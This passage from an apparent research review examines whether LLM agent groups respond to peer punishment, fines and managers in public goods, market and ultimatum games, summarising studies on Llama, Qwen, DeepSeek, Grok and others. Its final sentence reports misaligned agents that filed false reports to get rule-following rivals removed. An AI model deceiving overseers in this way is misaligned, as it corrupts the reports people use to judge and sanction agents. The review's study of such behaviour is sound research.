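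The main patterns for Llama and o1-mini largely held when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story. But they ran these models between January and March 2025, so the results may not describe current models. Evidence on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a somewhat newer model, is mixed. It almost always defected in the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues. But in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that it always contributed something, and on average half its tokens, in a 20-round public goods game without sanctions or communication. Whether a model free rides therefore seems to depend heavily on the game and the prompt.

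### Groups that contributed less when they could punish

Two studies from 2026 added punishment to the standard four-player game, with 20 tokens per player, ten rounds and fines three times the fee for imposing them. This is close to the game in which Fehr and Gächter found that people contributed much more when they could fine one another. Both studies used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest had about 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

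In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models on a single consumer graphics card. Four of the nine models with enough data for a comparison contributed significantly less in the final round with punishment than without it. The largest drop was 53% of the endowment, or almost 11 tokens. Two models never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change.

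The other models punished heavily. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 percent of runs and spent 2.5 tokens each per round. At a ratio of 3, where each token spent removes three from the target, this destroys 10 tokens per agent per round, nearly all of the 12 tokens that full cooperation adds to a player's earnings. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of these models respond to punishment in the opposite way from groups of people.

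That conclusion may be too strong, because there was very little free riding to deter. Without punishment, eight of the eleven models already contributed at least 78 percent of their tokens in the final round. Only one, Qwen3-32B, showed the decline in contributions that punishment usually prevents in people. When nearly everyone contributes, most fines will fall on contributors. In the deterrence condition, this raises *q*, the chance that a cooperator is fined, but barely raises *p*. A better test would use models that free ride when nobody can punish them.

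Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured whom the agents fined. The study used six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, so the results don't mix differences in size with differences between developers. The last column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means that higher contributors received more:

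| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every model size, whereas in the experiment with people that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised them by about 12 tokens. Models at three of the six sizes clearly fined high contributors more than low ones. The smallest model and the 3-billion-parameter model hardly distinguished between the two, and the largest fined low contributors more, as most people do. Teo warns that this targeting also changed with the prompt's wording and that the result needs replication. The program that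 read the agents' replies counted any reply it couldn't interpret as a decision not to punish, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher.

The agents hardly responded to the incentives that punishment created, which may be more revealing than their choice of targets. If the last column counts punishment points, each of which removed 3 tokens, then every token contributed by the 1.5-billion model led to about 1.9 tokens in extra fines, on top of the 0.6 that a contributor gives up anyway. A reward-maximising learner would soon stop contributing, but these agents still contributed 10.8 tokens in the final round. With the largest model, by the same calculation, each contributed token avoided 0.75 tokens in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 given up. Contributing was therefore the better choice on average, but contributions did not rise.

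### Whether agents choose to pay for punishment

In those two studies, researchers prompted agents to say how much they wanted to punish each group member. Agents that write their own rules could adopt punishment without being asked about it. *Internal vs. External* tested this with six copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ten of its 30 deliberations took place in a public goods game. Each agent received 10 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally. Agents could also spend 1 to 3 tokens on punishment, and each token spent removed 3 from the target.

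Every ten rounds, the agents proposed rules and voted on them. In the public goods game, they adopted minimum contributions, transfers to the poorest members and automatic deductions. Across the study's three games, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of administrative penalty, but none proposed peer punishment.

The researchers compared these rules with others they found by evolutionary search. A program had the same model repeatedly rewrite a set of rules, ran simulated games with each version and built on those that scored well. The winning set for the public goods game required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who had contributed less in the previous round.

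*Internal vs. External* attributes the difference to self-governing groups' reluctance to impose sanctions on their own members. This explanation is doubtful, because the 29 groups with administrative penalties were willing to penalise members, but not at their own expense. They had good reason to avoid the expense, since an overseer eliminated the agent with the least wealth every ten rounds, and paying to punish others increased an agent's own risk of elimination.

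The two methods also started with different information. The instructions for the evolutionary search described the punishing action, the tokens it required and its effect, and explained that free riding was each player's best response. The standard prompt asking agents to propose rules mentioned none of this, although the agents had seen the punishing action during play. The search's score also fell when agents spent tokens on punishment, so the search favoured rules that threatened a small penalty but rarely required anyone to impose it.

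Groups with the evolved rules accumulated more wealth than groups that wrote their own, but punishment may not have affected the result. According to the study's conflict scores, agents spent no tokens on punishment in any public goods run. The threat of punishment could still have deterred agents from withholding tokens. If all five of the others followed the punishment rule, an agent that withheld its 10 tokens would gain 7.5 and lose 15. But agents would have behaved the same way if they were just following the first rule, which was to contribute. Removing the punishment rule and keeping the instruction to contribute would distinguish between the two explanations.

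The researchers also reduced the multiplier to 0.75, so if everyone contributed 10 tokens, each got back only 7.5. Agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and did worse than agents with no rules. Either obedience to the rules or a credible threat of punishment could explain this result too.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, let agents punish one another in a market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded three goods. Each agent could produce only one good, which lowered its utility by 1, and gained 3 units of utility for every unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that received an offer could take the other side's goods without delivering its own. The prompt told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility.

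Agents could always talk to one another, and seven of the eight conditions added a further mechanism. In one of them, an agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from anyone else, and everyone learned that a sanction had taken place. The game lasted 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added programmed cheats after rounds 50, 100 and 150, and summed the average utility of the honest agents:

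| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades for both sides | 359 | 1,556 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

The condition with costly sanctions ranked last of the eight. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding. Free riding could explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why the agents did so much worse than with talk alone, because if nobody had punished, the market should have worked roughly as it did without sanctions.

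Most of the difference must come from something else, and it was already present before the first cheats arrived. If fees and fines account for all of it, each agent spent an average of about 0.65 units per round on punishment in the first 50 rounds, which would be too much. The agents may instead have traded less because they expected sanctions. The difference could also be due to chance, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. A count of the sanctions would show which explanation is right. Without one, the experiment establishes only that the group did badly when agents could punish each other, not whether they were willing to pay to do so.

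### Ratings, conversation and managers

In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, agents rated their group members from −1 to 1, and the ratings affected who played with whom in later rounds. A negative rating weakened the link between two agents four times as much as an equally strong positive rating strengthened it, and an agent whose links became too weak could lose its place in the game. Agents gave up nothing by rating someone, so they had no reason to leave the rating to others.

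Agents that contributed less than their groupmates received lower ratings and became less likely to start a group of their own, but this barely changed what they contributed next. The estimated correction was 0.068, not significant at the 5 percent level, compared with an additional 0.390 when agents could talk before contributing. Fewer than 1 percent of agents were ever shut out, so the threat of exclusion may have been weak.

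Reminding an agent of its own standard raised contributions more clearly than other agents' disapproval did, even though the reminder carried no penalty. In some conditions, the researchers privately asked each agent what others typically contributed and what people ought to contribute, then included its answers in its next prompt. This raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10 in all four models tested (GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters).

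Muralidharan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that groups of language models do respond to sanctions, including *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study of different punishment strategies. Seyedin and colleagues provide some evidence from more capable models, though the sanctions came from a manager rather than from peers.

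In one experiment, five players took part in a 20-round game. One of them, the manager, saw everyone's contributions and could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 from a player as a fine or gave a player 3 as a reward. Grok 3 contributed something in 16 percent of its decisions when it had no manager and couldn't communicate, and in all of them when it had a manager and could communicate. In a separate comparison, communication alone raised its contribution rate from 4.5 to 95 percent, so it may account for most of the improvement.

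Groups that combined five of the six models give a cleaner comparison, because agents could communicate in all of them. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in at least 99 percent of decisions. Without a manager, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, and only half a point lower in the mix that didn't. This is fairly good evidence that some models behave differently when someone has power over their payoffs. The manager could also reward agents, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from fines.

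Communication accounted for much of the cooperation, as it did in the experiments with people by Ostrom and colleagues and by Janssen and colleagues. Language models have an additional reason to respond to messages, because they learned their habits from text. A model can read what the group wants in a message, but has to infer it from a record of lost tokens.

### Possible reasons why fines have so little effect

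One possible explanation is that models repeat published experiments instead of responding to the game they are playing. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, so turning down a low offer is costly punishment. In one variant, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected every offer below 40. Only one model of twelve did so reliably, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. Among the others, Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. That threshold is close to the usual one for people and does not reflect the changed payoff.

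Memorised behaviour of this kind could explain why agents punish when there is hardly anyone to deter, but it does not explain the fall in contributions well. The best-known published result is that punishment makes people contribute more, so models that repeated it should have contributed more too. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict how they played.

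Prompt wording probably changes the size of the effect more than its direction. In a prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Teo tested four names for the same penalty. With the 14-billion-parameter model, agents contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the penalty was named "punishment" and 5.9 when it was named "points". That gap is more than twice as large as the original effect of adding punishment. But harsher names did not consistently lower contributions, and in 15 of the 16 combinations of name and model size, agents contributed less than they did without punishment.

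Whether the prompt reports fines may affect how agents respond to them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told each agent how many punishment tokens it had received in recent rounds. The history in Teo's published prompts lists contributions and earnings but does not list fines separately. An agent that has to infer a fine from lower earnings may not connect it with what it contributed, especially if it is a small model.

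Teo also found almost no retaliation. At every model size, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Revenge therefore doesn't explain why some of these models fined high contributors. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already did so in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. The lack of retaliation doesn't explain why punishment failed either, since in experiments with people, punishment works better when nobody can retaliate. It is another sign that fines had little influence on how agents later contributed or punished.

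The remaining explanation, a lack of learning between rounds, probably accounts for most of the weak response in small models. Teo's agents kept their contributions steady or raised them, whereas people's contributions decline, and telling the agents that a round was the last made almost no difference. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would contribute, it did respond, giving about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from them, much as many people do. But it did not seem to work out from earlier rounds how its own choices affected its earnings.

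Larger or more recent models may do better. Grok 3 changed its behaviour when a manager could sanction it. In the orchard game described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 kept track of whether its zaps were working. Developers could also train models on the outcomes of games with fines, so that a fine would change the policy itself, as it does for other reinforcement learners.

Another difficulty is that most of these groups consisted of copies of a single model. Punishment helps human groups partly because they contain both free riders and people willing to fine them. Identical agents tend either to contribute together, which leaves nobody to deter, or to defect together, which leaves few contributors to punish the defectors. A fairer test of peer punishment would place a few persistent free riders among agents with different habits.

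A sanction can also protect a group by removing the offender, even if no agent changes its behaviour. Removal suits agents with fixed weights better than fines do, because the target doesn't have to learn anything. But removal also makes it more important to identify the right target. The misaligned agents that Ye and Steinhardt studied used false reports to remove rivals that had followed the rules.
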